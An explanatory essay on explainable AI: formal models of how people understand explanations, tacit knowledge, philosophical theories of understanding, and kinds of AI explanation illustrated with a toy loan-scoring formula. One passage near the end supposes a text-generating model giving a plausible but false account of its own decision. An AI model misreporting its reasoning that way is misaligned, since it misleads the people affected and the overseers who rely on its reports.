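# Can human understanding of explanations be modelled formally, and why does tacit knowledge resist being written down?

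## What do "explanation", "understanding" and "tacit knowledge" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people. The system to be explained is a trained AI model, such as one that reads scans or scores loan applications. Researchers have built many kinds of explanation, but have found it harder to say when a person has understood one. That difficulty leads to older questions. Philosophers have long asked what understanding is, and philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued about how much of a skilled person's knowledge anyone could write down.

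A doctor in an emergency department might open a chest X-ray that an AI model has flagged. A short report gives the suspected condition, and an outline on the image marks the region that most influenced the model's output. The doctor compares the outlined patch with the other lung, considers the patient's cough and decides that the model is probably right. The report contains nothing about what a healthy lung looks like, or which shadows come from the equipment rather than the chest. The doctor knows these things from years of training but could not easily list them.

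Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians a series of chest X-rays, each with a correct diagnosis attached. Some of the images also carried an annotation showing where the condition was visible. Annotations raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66% on average (p = 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). For radiologists, who read such images for a living, the gain was 3.41% and not statistically significant. These results do not establish that annotations help physicians with less training more, because the regression has no term for an interaction between annotation and specialty, and a significant gain in one group beside a non-significant gain in another does not show that the gains differ. The study also tested only correct advice,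 and "AI" was just a label on some of it.

Radiologists in the qualitative study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described AI support for chest X-rays as an aid that depends on the clinician's ability to judge plausibility and recognise artefacts. One of them said that doctors "must know enough to check whether the AI is right or wrong". *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* similarly divides medical expertise into a part that textbooks, guidelines and formal teaching can convey and a part that grows out of experience and practice.

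### Explanations and their recipients

The word "explanation" can mean an object or an act. The object may be a paragraph of text or a picture, such as the outline on the X-ray. A picture that marks the pixels that mattered most to an AI model's output is called a saliency map. The act is one party's attempt to make something clear to another. The person who receives the explanation is called the recipient, or the "explainee" in much of the literature.

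Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, treats explanation as both a process and a product, and borrows two terms from knowledge management research to describe how an explanation passes from one person to another. In sense-reading, an analyst studies and interprets evidence about the AI model. In sense-giving, the analyst selects some of that evidence and presents it through an interface. The recipient then does their own sense-reading, with a different background and different assumptions, so two people can take different meanings from the same display. Zhong bases two working definitions on this account. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account that is meant to make an event understandable. Zhong concedes that neither definition provides a scale for measurement,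 because what counts as "meaningful" varies with a person's task and background knowledge. Among other authors, some hold that an AI model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, some hold the reverse, and many use the words interchangeably.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on the exchange between the parties. It describes explanation as something the explainer, who may be a person or an interactive system, builds together with the recipient while each monitors the other. By that standard, a saliency map is a rather limited explanation if the recipient can't ask questions about it.

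An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the AI model produces its outputs. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the recipient, who can misread even a perfectly faithful explanation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) is about the gap between what an explanation was meant to communicate and what the recipient comprehends. People may fill in missing information with a wrong guess, and they tend to reason about machines by analogy with human behaviour. The paper also distinguishes why an AI model behaved as it did from why that behaviour is correct. The doctor's outline concerns the first question, but a hurried doctor could easily take it for an argument that the diagnosis is right.

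A recipient model is a mathematical description of how a recipient interprets an explanation. It is a model of a person, and should not be confused with the AI model. In the barest notation it is a function R that takes an explanation e and the recipient's background b, and returns the conclusion c that the recipient will draw:

c = R(e, b)

A radiologist and a hospital administrator may look at the same e but differ in b, so a good recipient model will often give them a different c. Task-specific intuition is the part of b that covers what the recipient knows or assumes about the task before seeing any explanation.

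Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a recipient model for saliency maps. They assume that people who have seen no explanation expect an AI model to decide as they would themselves. People who see a saliency map compare it with the explanation they would have given, and the theory models this comparison using a law from cognitive science about how people generalise between similar things. In a preregistered user study, the theory quantitatively matched participants' predictions of an image classifier's decisions. Simulatability is a person's success at predicting an AI model's outputs on new inputs. A recipient model, by contrast, is accurate when it predicts what the person will conclude, including when the person is wrong about the AI model.

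### Understanding, knowing that and knowing how

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes understanding from knowledge. In its example, a person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, with hardly any idea why it rains. Understanding usually takes more work and concerns how things are connected. Someone who understands why a coffee cup spilled, for instance, connects the spill with its cause, such as a knee jostling the table. Philosophers say that the person must "grasp" this connection, which takes more than believing that it holds. Many of them think that grasp shows in what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. People readily assume they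 know how a helicopter gets its lift, and many are mistaken.

The mechanic's case also involves the distinction between knowing that a statement is true and knowing how to do something. Intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but other philosophers disagree. Buschmeier and colleagues use the distinction to classify what a recipient may gain from an explanation. They call knowing that "comprehension" and knowing how "enabledness", and each can be shallow or deep.

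Their example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 bottles" by repeating a block of instructions for as long as a counter stays above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the block repeats. A learner with deep comprehension sees how the falling counter ends the repetition, and may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, while deep enabledness lets the learner rewrite the program to correct the grammar. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to depend on each other in most cases, since complicated actions tend to need some comprehension. They also treat the difference between understanding and knowledge as marginal for their purposes, so "understanding" in the XAI literature can mean something weaker than it does in philosophy.

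After reading the report, the doctor in the emergency department knows that the AI model relied on the outlined region. Judging whether the region looks diseased requires knowing how, an ability the doctor had before the report arrived. Much everyday explanation also depends on what the recipient already knows or can do. "Traffic" completely explains a late arrival if the listener has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the right "conceptual scaffolding".

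### Tacit knowledge and three senses of codification

A listener could spell out some of that scaffolding on request, whereas tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot state, or cannot state fully. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a scientist turned philosopher, whose slogan was that we know more than we can tell. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of textbook lists of the symptoms of each disease, which are useless to a student who has not learnt to apply them at the bedside. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that the slogan leaves open whether a person cannot tell everything at one time or cannot ever tell it.

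The physician Stephen Henry, in the journal of the Polanyi Society, gives an example closer to the doctor's report, a step-by-step procedure for diagnosing a rash. Only someone who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn will choose the right procedure, and only someone with medical training can interpret its steps. The procedure also presupposes a patient who found the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, and that threshold varies between cultures.

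Codification means writing down knowledge, and people use the word in at least three senses: writing a text that describes a skill, one from which a person can acquire it, or one that a machine can execute. A food writer can describe how a baker makes a sourdough loaf accurately enough that readers know what the baker does, though none of them could bake one afterwards. A recipe for beginners succeeds only if a novice who follows it ends up with a decent loaf. A program for a bread machine succeeds if the machine produces bread once somebody has put in flour, water and yeast. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another, since the machine's program would teach a novice little about dough, and the machine could not execute a recipe's instruction to "knead until smooth".

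The beginner's recipe is the hard case, because its success depends partly on the beginner. Polanyi argued that a teacher who relies on a pupil's intelligent effort has not fully defined what the pupil must do. If the pupil succeeds, he has discovered for himself something the teacher could not tell him. By this argument, a text can pass on a skill without stating all of it.

Writing is also only one part of codifying knowledge. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides codification into building a model, creating a language and writing messages. Before anyone can write instructions for making bread, somebody has to decide which properties of the dough matter and find words for them.

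Many disputes about tacit knowledge depend on which sense of codification the parties have in mind. One such dispute concerns a home bread machine. In 1995 the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described how the engineers developing it could not get tasty bread out of their prototype. A master baker could not tell them what they needed to know, so a team member apprenticed herself to him, and one day she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi presented the finished machine and its manual as the baker's tacit knowledge made explicit.

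Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that claim by making bread with and without such a machine and analysing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that its users supply much of what is missing. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, similarly thinks that the designers replaced the baker's problem with a new one that a machine could handle. He also doubts that the twist explains the taste, because he thinks kneading does not affect the taste of bread. Nobody in this dispute denies that the machine works, so a text that a machine can execute exists for some version of the task. It remains unclear whether anybody has described what the baker knew, or could teach it from the manual.

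There is a similar dispute about cycling. Polanyi worked out that a rider travelling at speed v with an angle of imbalance α must, to stay upright, steer a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. People don't use this formula to ride, but the sociologist Harry Collins, co-author of the bread study, noted that a robot with faster reactions might. He concluded that this aspect of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that a robot can hardly change how a human cyclist knows what she knows. The formula describes the task and leaves her knowledge of how to perform it unchanged.

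Collins's classification of the ways to make knowledge explicit helps to locate the disagreement. Charles Lowney sets it out in the same issue of the Polanyi Society's journal as Henry's article. A person can lengthen a text, translate it from one form into another, build a machine that models the activity, or explain the activity scientifically. Cycling can be made explicit in the last two ways, since the robot would be a machine that models it and the formula is a scientific explanation of it, but neither would enable a child to ride a bicycle.

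### How the two questions connect

The first question is whether mathematics can describe a person's understanding of an explanation, especially an explanation of an AI model, exactly enough to predict that understanding and test the prediction. The second is whether people can write down in full, as rules, the knowledge they use in skill and judgement. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly studied the first question, and philosophers and sociologists the second. Both questions involve b, the term for what the recipient brings to an explanation.

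A recipient model without that term would have the radiologist and the administrator draw the same conclusion from the same saliency map, so the modeller has to specify it somehow. Polanyi held that no statement carries conviction until somebody understands it, and that "all understanding is tacit". If he was right, every reading of an explanation rests on something the reader cannot put into words, and it may be impossible for a modeller to represent all of it.

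That conclusion needs a further step, because others may still be able to measure what a person knows but cannot state. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, the recipient supplies the decision she would have made and the explanation she would have given, and she can do so without knowing how she arrives at them. But Henry, following Collins, holds that no universal, explicit rule is possible for judgements that depend on social context. His example is a formula that would predict how satisfied patients are with their doctors. A recipient model for doctors who read AI reports would be a fairly similar formula.

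Experiments can partly settle this. A researcher could fit a recipient model to one group of doctors and one set of scans, and check whether it predicts the conclusions of other doctors in a different hospital. If it did so repeatedly, that would suggest that whatever the doctors cannot say is either captured in b or makes little difference to their conclusions. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a crude recipient model will fail whether or not anything tacit is involved. Even if the model succeeded and a machine could run it, a medical student might learn nothing from it about reading an X-ray.

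## What does it take to understand an explanation rather than merely accept it?

Suppose a small road bridge collapses one winter under a lorry full of gravel. An inquiry finds that salt water had leaked through a worn joint in the road surface and rusted one of the steel hangers that held up the deck. The hanger broke under the lorry, and the bridge had no spare hanger to take over its load. A clerk who types up the report memorises its main finding, that the bridge fell because a rusted hanger broke. A bridge inspector who reads the report can also say what would have saved the bridge, such as a new seal in the joint or a lower weight limit. Both rightly accept the explanation, but most people would say that the inspector understands it and the clerk hardly does.

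### Hempel's exclusion of understanding

The most influential theory of explanation of the last century had no place for this difference. The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), treated a scientific explanation as an argument. Its premises state at least one general law and some particular facts, and its conclusion is a sentence that describes what happened. One of his examples is a copper rod that gets longer when somebody heats it. With C for "is copper", H for "is heated", L for "lengthens" and r for the rod, the explanation runs:

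For every x, if Cx and Hx, then Lx
Cr and Hr
Therefore Lr

Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model and added a statistical version in which the laws make the event probable rather than certain. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, lists the conditions for a good explanation, none of which mentions a person. The argument must be valid or at least inductively strong, the general laws must be essential to it, and its premises must be testable and true.

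Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like the logician's concept of proof, makes no reference to any particular person. He accepted that explaining something to a person means making them understand it, and that an account which does this for one person may mean nothing to another. But he thought proofs also vary in this way. An argument that convinces a beginner in geometry may not count as a proof to a mathematician, and the mathematician's proof may baffle the beginner, yet logicians define "proof" without mentioning readers. Hempel treated what satisfies a particular person as a separate matter, which he called pragmatic. He recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man only needed to hear that the set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. He might have been content with that answer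 even if he had no idea how a thermostat works.

In terms of the recipient model c = R(e, b), Hempel analysed the explanation e and left R and the recipient's background b to psychologists. The clerk's sentence about the hanger is an abbreviated argument of the kind he had in mind. Anyone could complete it by adding a law about how much weight rusted steel can bear. It would then be a good explanation whether the clerk or the inspector recited it.

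The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks that Hempel equated scientific understanding with explanation, which would make the notion of understanding redundant. But Hu points to several passages in which Hempel wrote that explanation aims at understanding, by which he meant seeing an event as an instance of a general pattern, so that it was to be expected. Those passages are hard to reconcile with the claim that an explanation's quality doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Hu suggests resolving this by taking a good explanation to be one that would produce understanding in an ideal scientist, though he admits that Hempel never said so. Such a scientist can tell whether the premises are true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the laws to other cases. On this reading, Hempel's theory does include a recipient of the explanation, whose b has no gaps.

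Philosophers had several reasons for bringing understanding back. Hempel worried mainly that a bad explanation can produce the feeling of understanding as easily as a good one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Michael Friedman answered in 1974 that a state can be partly psychological without being merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, yet few people consider it merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim objected that people want explanations because they want to understand, so a theory that leaves out understanding leaves out the purpose of explaining. De Regt then separated the feeling of understanding from the achievement, and argued that a person can have either without the other.

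### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have evidence that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of how well people judge their own understanding. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated their understanding of 48 items on a seven-point scale. They then wrote out, in as much detail as they could, how four of the items worked, such as a zip or a cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain, and the same happened with other groups. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

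According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work, which they tend to overestimate. People who think they know a country's capital are usually right, but they may think they understand how a lock works when they know only what it looks like and what it is for.

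However, the fall in ratings does not precisely measure what a person fails to understand. The second rating is still a self-report, even if a more sober one. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so part of the drop may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

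*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on experiments by Keil and his co-authors to argue that scientists could be subject to the same illusion. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay people's explanatory understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and mentions recent views that scientists' understanding may not be so different. If an experimenter asked the clerk whether he understood why the bridge fell, the clerk might well say yes and mean it, so any serious test has to measure something other than his confidence.

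### Knowing the cause

Many philosophers of science have taken understanding to be a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of causes. On this view, perhaps the inspector just knows more than the clerk. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, defends the view but also describes a case that challenges it. All his dashboard gauges go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He is then in the clerk's position, because he has an excellent reason to believe, correctly, that the switch caused the failure, but has no idea how a switch could do that.

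A student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see why the theorem depends on those steps, and more information of the same kind might not help. Grimm concludes that grasping an explanation also requires the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. He still counts understanding as a kind of knowledge, arguing that some beliefs are richer than others and that the richer ones include this ability.

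A mathematician can do a lot with Woodward's idea. Let J be 1 if the joint leaked and 0 if it did not, let W be 1 if a heavy lorry crossed, and let S be 1 if the bridge had a spare hanger. Whether the bridge falls, F, is then

F = J × W × (1 − S)

On the day of the collapse, J and W were 1 and S was 0, so F was 1. Changing J to 0 makes F equal to 0, which is the inspector's point about the seal. The three variables can combine in eight ways, and an examiner could score people by how many of the eight values of F they get right. The clerk's sentence covers the combination that occurred, and he would have to guess the other seven.

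A score like this would not capture how someone came to be right. Grimm imagines a blacksmith who usually heats his anvil until a chestnut on it is about to burst, then touches the chestnut with his hammer at that exact moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. A passer-by called Becky correctly concludes that the blow did it. On any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, because the heat would have burst the chestnut, so Grimm denies that she understands. He is arguing against Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that a person can understand despite this sort of luck, as long as her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together. If Grimm is right, a formal account needs to record how each belief arose as well as whether it is correct.

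Understanding also comes in degrees, an idea central to Khalifa's version of the knowledge view in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017). He defines the explanatory nexus of an event as all its correct explanations and the relations between them. Other things being equal, a person who grasps more of the nexus understands better. A diagram of arrows is a natural formal model of what a person grasps. The clerk's diagram has a single arrow, from the broken hanger to the fall. The inspector's has a chain that begins with the leak, and separate arrows for the lorry and the missing spare. Khalifa stresses that the shape matters as well as the number of factors, since two causes acting in sequence differ from two acting independently.

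Counting arrows would not always settle who understands better. If one person has a very accurate explanation but little evidence for it, and another has a less accurate explanation but good evidence, Khalifa accepts that there may be no clear answer. He also lets the context decide how much understanding is enough. He knows that pressing the pedal makes his car go, which counts as understanding when he is driving in Vermont but not in a repair shop. By a similarly relaxed standard, the clerk may understand the collapse well enough to discuss it at dinner.

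Some philosophers think that no amount of knowledge is enough for understanding. Bradford Skow's example is a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red. Palmira (2019), in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Khalifa answers that understanding does involve abilities, but only the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard bad ones. By that standard, a clerk who had learnt the inspector's whole diagram by heart would lack understanding, since he has tested nothing. But it also means that the diagram does not represent everything the inspector's understanding involves.

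### Grasp and ability

According to McSweeney's *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically when she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it, and that grasping the explanation is more than knowing it. Someone can know that water consists of H2O molecules without grasping this, for example because she has no idea how the hydrogen and oxygen are related. Similarly, the clerk knows that a hanger broke but may have no picture of how hangers carry the weight of a road.

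Strevens thinks that a deductive argument of the right sort can represent a causal process, so logic can describe the explanation itself in detail. Grasp, which he describes as direct mental apprehension, has no comparable formal description. McSweeney goes further and connects grasp with a kind of experience. A person who reads how much larger the sun is than the earth may know the ratio but not grasp it until she looks at a scale model and sees it as showing the same fact. McSweeney also thinks that people can grasp falsehoods in this way. If grasp is an experience, two people could give the same answers to every question about an explanation while only one of them had the experience, and their answers would not show which one.

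Other philosophers identify understanding with what a person can do. De Regt and others with similar views hold that people who understand can draw new inferences and deal with cases they have not met before. In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) observes that understanding something is related to being able to manipulate it, but he requires only mental manipulation because understanding is mental. The inspector can imagine taking the lorry off the bridge, or adding a second hanger, and follow what happens. For Wilkenfeld, which mental representations count also depends on their practical effects.

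Ability is the easiest of these ideas to measure, because an examiner can set problems and record the results. But the choice of problems affects who does better. An inspector who does well on steel bridges may do badly on stone ones. A harder problem is that the clerk could, in principle, memorise the answers. With three variables, he would need to learn only eight results to match the inspector on every question about this bridge. Questions about new bridges would reveal the difference between them, unless he had memorised those answers too.

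### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, uses an example to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely accepting it. A fellow graduate student memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it down quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician instead remembers a few essentials and some general methods, and rebuilds the rest when she needs it.

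Wilkenfeld proposes that this is what understanding consists in. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and smaller representation. She must also have some sense of which information is relevant. To measure size he borrows the idea of minimum description length from statistics. The total length of a description has two parts,

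L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unsaid about the data. His simplest example is a long string of digits that alternates between 0 and 1. Nobody needs to memorise the string, because the rule and the first digit are enough to reproduce it.

The same sum works for the bridge. Suppose that the inquiry considered ten yes-or-no facts, including whether the paint was fresh and whether it was a Sunday. Ten such facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a table that records with a 1 or a 0 whether the bridge would fall in each case takes 1,024 bits. If only the leak, the lorry and the spare hanger matter, a much shorter text will do:

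falls if leak and lorry and no spare

This has 36 characters, including spaces, so it takes 288 bits at eight bits per character. Someone who has it can work out the whole table. A clerk who had memorised the table would answer every question as well as the inspector, but he would need 1,024 bits where she needs 288, so by Wilkenfeld's measure she would understand better. The original clerk's one sentence is a short representation, but he can generate very little from it.

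The second part of the formula allows for rules that are not quite right. If the rule failed in five of the 1,024 cases, the description would have to list them. Each exception takes ten bits to identify, and ten more bits can record how many there are, so the total is 288 + 10 + 50 = 348 bits, still about a third of the table. This bears on a dispute about whether a person can understand something through a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Catherine Elgin's example of a child who believes that human beings descended from apes. Strictly speaking this is false, since humans and the other great apes had a common ancestor, but Elgin thinks the child has some understanding of evolution. Similarly, a false rule can shorten a description if it saves more bits than its exceptions add. Wilkenfeld keeps the requirement of accuracy, at least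 until he is given a good reason to drop it.

One objection is that a short code may be useless to a person. A computer can shorten the text of a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols, and a compressed file of the inquiry's report would be smaller than the report, but memorising either file would not help anyone understand the proof or the collapse. Wilkenfeld replies that his theory is about people, so compression counts only if a person could use it to reconstruct the information. He regards this link to human minds as an advantage.

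The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory partly informal, because "usable by a person" lacks the exact definition that description length has, and what is usable varies between people. Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. But most explanations that people give each other are short, and then the language matters a good deal. The 288 bits above cover the letters of the word "leak", but not the knowledge that a leaking joint lets in salt water or that salt water rusts steel. A reader who lacked that knowledge would need a longer text, and an engineer could manage with a shorter one. The measure therefore depends on b, the recipient's background, and is complete only if somebody can say what b contains.

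A later proposal, *Compressing Graphs*, combines compression with the idea that people understand things as connected structures. It models the content of a person's understanding as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, that can be compressed. That would suit the inspector, whose knowledge of the bridge looks more like a diagram than a sentence.

### Comprehension and enabledness

Researchers who build explanations for AI models need a notion of understanding they can assess in practice, even while philosophers disagree about what grasp is. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension (knowing that) from enabledness (knowing how), partly to provide a basis for measurement. They take the distinction's two levels, shallow and deep, from educational research.

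The clerk has shallow comprehension of the collapse because he knows only one isolated fact about it. A lorry driver who obeys a weight limit without knowing the reason for it has shallow enabledness and perhaps no comprehension. The inspector has deep comprehension, and she also has deep enabledness if she can decide which of the county's other bridges to close. Another reader could follow every link in the inquiry's report and still not know how to inspect a joint.

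A deeper explanation is not always better. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that people often want a single fact or a single action, and find a long explanation annoying. An explanation should suit the recipient's purpose. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan on an AI model's recommendation. If the bank tells him that his income counted most heavily against him, he comprehends something about the decision. He may still not know whether a slightly higher income would have changed it, which is one of Woodward's questions and probably the one he cares about. Experiments in which people try to predict an AI model's outputs test for this kind of knowledge.

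Another of their examples is English grammar. Many native speakers use the present progressive ("I am reading") correctly and notice other people's mistakes with it, although they may never have thought about the rule. A German learner can know that the form combines "am", "is" or "are" with a verb ending in "-ing" and describes events in progress, and still use it in the wrong places, because standard German has no equivalent form. The learner might do better than the native speaker in a written test on the rule, but would almost certainly do worse in conversation. A recipient model fitted only to written answers would therefore underestimate the native speaker's grasp of the form.

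## Why does AI have so many kinds of explanation?

The bank that turned down the loan applicant could explain its refusal by telling him which facts counted against him, what would have got him the loan, or how it treated a similar applicant. Researchers have built separate methods for each of these kinds of explanation and for several others, and the results often seem to conflict. If the AI model is simple enough, anyone can check by hand whether they really conflict.

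Suppose the bank's AI model computes a score from three numbers, all in tens of thousands of pounds:

score = 0.5 × income + savings − 2 × debts

It recommends a loan if the score is at least 5. The applicant earns £80,000, has £20,000 in savings and owes £20,000, so his numbers are (8, 2, 2). His score is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2, and the bank refuses him.

### The main kinds and how they work

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. To work out the shares, somebody has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. An average applicant with the numbers (6, 3, 1) scores 4, two points more than this applicant. His income is 2 higher than the average, which adds 1 point to his score at half a point each. His savings are 1 lower, which takes away 1 point, and his debts are 1 higher, which takes away 2. The shares change if the bank compares him with a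 typical accepted applicant instead.

| Compared with | Income | Savings | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (6, 3, 1), score 4 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Typical accepted applicant (8, 4, 0.5), score 7 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −5 |

Both sets of shares are correct. His income counts in his favour compared with the average applicant, but makes no difference compared with the accepted applicant, who earns the same.

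The arithmetic is this easy only because the three features add up. SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's work, also handles features that interact. It considers every order in which the features could change from the comparison case to the actual one, and averages the difference each feature makes. The bridge's collapse required a leaking joint, a heavy lorry and the lack of a spare hanger. If the comparison is a bridge where all three were different, the deck falls only when the last of them changes. Each comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a share of one third. Zhong notes that nobody can interpret SHAP's shares without knowing the background population used for the comparison.

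A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the applicant's debts were 0.5 instead of 2, he would score exactly 5 and get the loan. Savings of 5 or an income of 14 would also be enough, so a method that reports only one counterfactual has to select one of these. The applicant could easily misread the one about debts as advice to pay them off, but it assumes that his savings stay the same. If he spent all his savings on clearing his debts, he would have an income of 8 with no savings or debts, and he would score 4 and fail again. Zhong distinguishes a change that alters a prediction from an action that somebody can feasibly take. Identifying such an action requires further evidence about causes.

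Other methods explain an output with an example from the AI model's training data. The bank might show the applicant somebody with the numbers (8, 1, 1.5), who also scored 2 and was also refused. Their most obvious similarity is income, so he might conclude that earning £80,000 counts against people, although a higher income always raises the score. Alon Jacovi and colleagues give a similar case in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. An AI model classifies a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a photograph of a tiger. A viewer may think that the model relied on the cat family or on striped fur. If the same photograph were used to explain why the model had wrongly classified a lion as a non-carnivore, the viewer would instead look for differences between the lion and the tiger.

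A surrogate is a simple formula or set of rules that imitates a more complicated AI model. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how a method called LIME builds one. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's details, uses the AI model to classify each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. If LIME worked from the bank's scores, it would recover the weights 0.5, 1 and −2, since the bank's AI model is already linear. With a more complicated AI model, the surrogate is only approximately right, and only for people fairly similar to the applicant. Even so, LIME once revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

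Concept-based methods look for human ideas inside an AI model. A researcher might collect pictures of whiskers and test whether that concept influences how the model classifies a cat. This assumes that the model's internal categories match human ones closely enough to share a name. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the model may have registered "whiskers" because of long blades of grass behind the cat. Simpler versions of the method also show only that the model represents a concept, not that it uses the concept in its decisions.

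An explanation of the internal mechanism describes the parts that produce the output, such as the bank's formula. In a neural network, researchers look for a circuit, a group of connected units that does an identifiable job, and may switch it off to see whether the network behaves differently. A mechanism and a surrogate can look the same on paper, so Zhong classifies a printed rule by whether the AI model follows it or an analyst fitted it to the model's behaviour afterwards.

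Finally, an AI model that produces text can explain its decision in words. Jacovi and colleagues describe AI models that learn to do this from explanations written by people. Such a model might justify its verdict on the cat with "because it eats meat". If the bank's AI model could write, it might give the applicant a plausible but false explanation, such as that his debts were too high for his income. The formula never compares the two, and it deducts the same two points for £10,000 of debt whether the applicant is rich or poor. A written explanation therefore needs separate evidence, such as an experiment that changes the factor it mentions and records whether the decision changes too.

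### Pluralism and the attempts at unification

An ideal reasoner with the bank's formula could work out nearly all of this without being told. Applicants, programmers and regulators are not ideal reasoners, and they want to know different things. The applicant can use a counterfactual, while a regulator who suspects the bank of treating a whole group unfairly needs the formula. Pluralists conclude that something counts as an explanation only for a particular audience and purpose.

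Several recent definitions have this form. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of an AI model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four earlier definitions and produce a similar one. They define an explanation as information that contributes to somebody's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal, where that somebody represents a target group. In their example of a smart coffee machine, the owner and the person who repairs it belong to different target groups.

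*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) contains 112 questions meant to cover the needs of different users. In one example, an engineer gives a manager a ranked list of influential variables, believing that this explains the AI model. But the manager wants to know how a feasible intervention would change the prediction, and whether to trust the data.

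Under pluralism, if only the audience's satisfaction matters, the bank could defend any story that the applicant liked. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on detecting fake reviews, describes some explanations that are faithful but unusable and others that are user-friendly but have little to do with what the AI model did. A common standard might rule out both kinds, and researchers have proposed at least three, which unify rather different things.

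Merry and colleagues accept the pluralist definition but want one test of whether an AI model is inherently explainable. They represent the AI model as a graph whose points are operations and whose lines show how data passes between them. Some annotations describe what a part of the graph does and give evidence for this, while others explain how the parts combine. The AI model passes if valid annotations cover every part (structural coverage) and every combination (compositional coverage), up to the model as a whole.

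The bank's formula easily meets the standard set by Merry and colleagues. One annotation would state that each £10,000 of savings adds a point, citing the weight in the formula as evidence. Two more would cover income and debts, and a fourth would state that the three contributions are added together and that the bank lends when the total reaches 5. Merry and colleagues annotated PREDICT, a formula with 12 predictors that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. By their standard, an attribution such as "debts, −2" is evidence for a claim that somebody still has to make, rather than an explanation.

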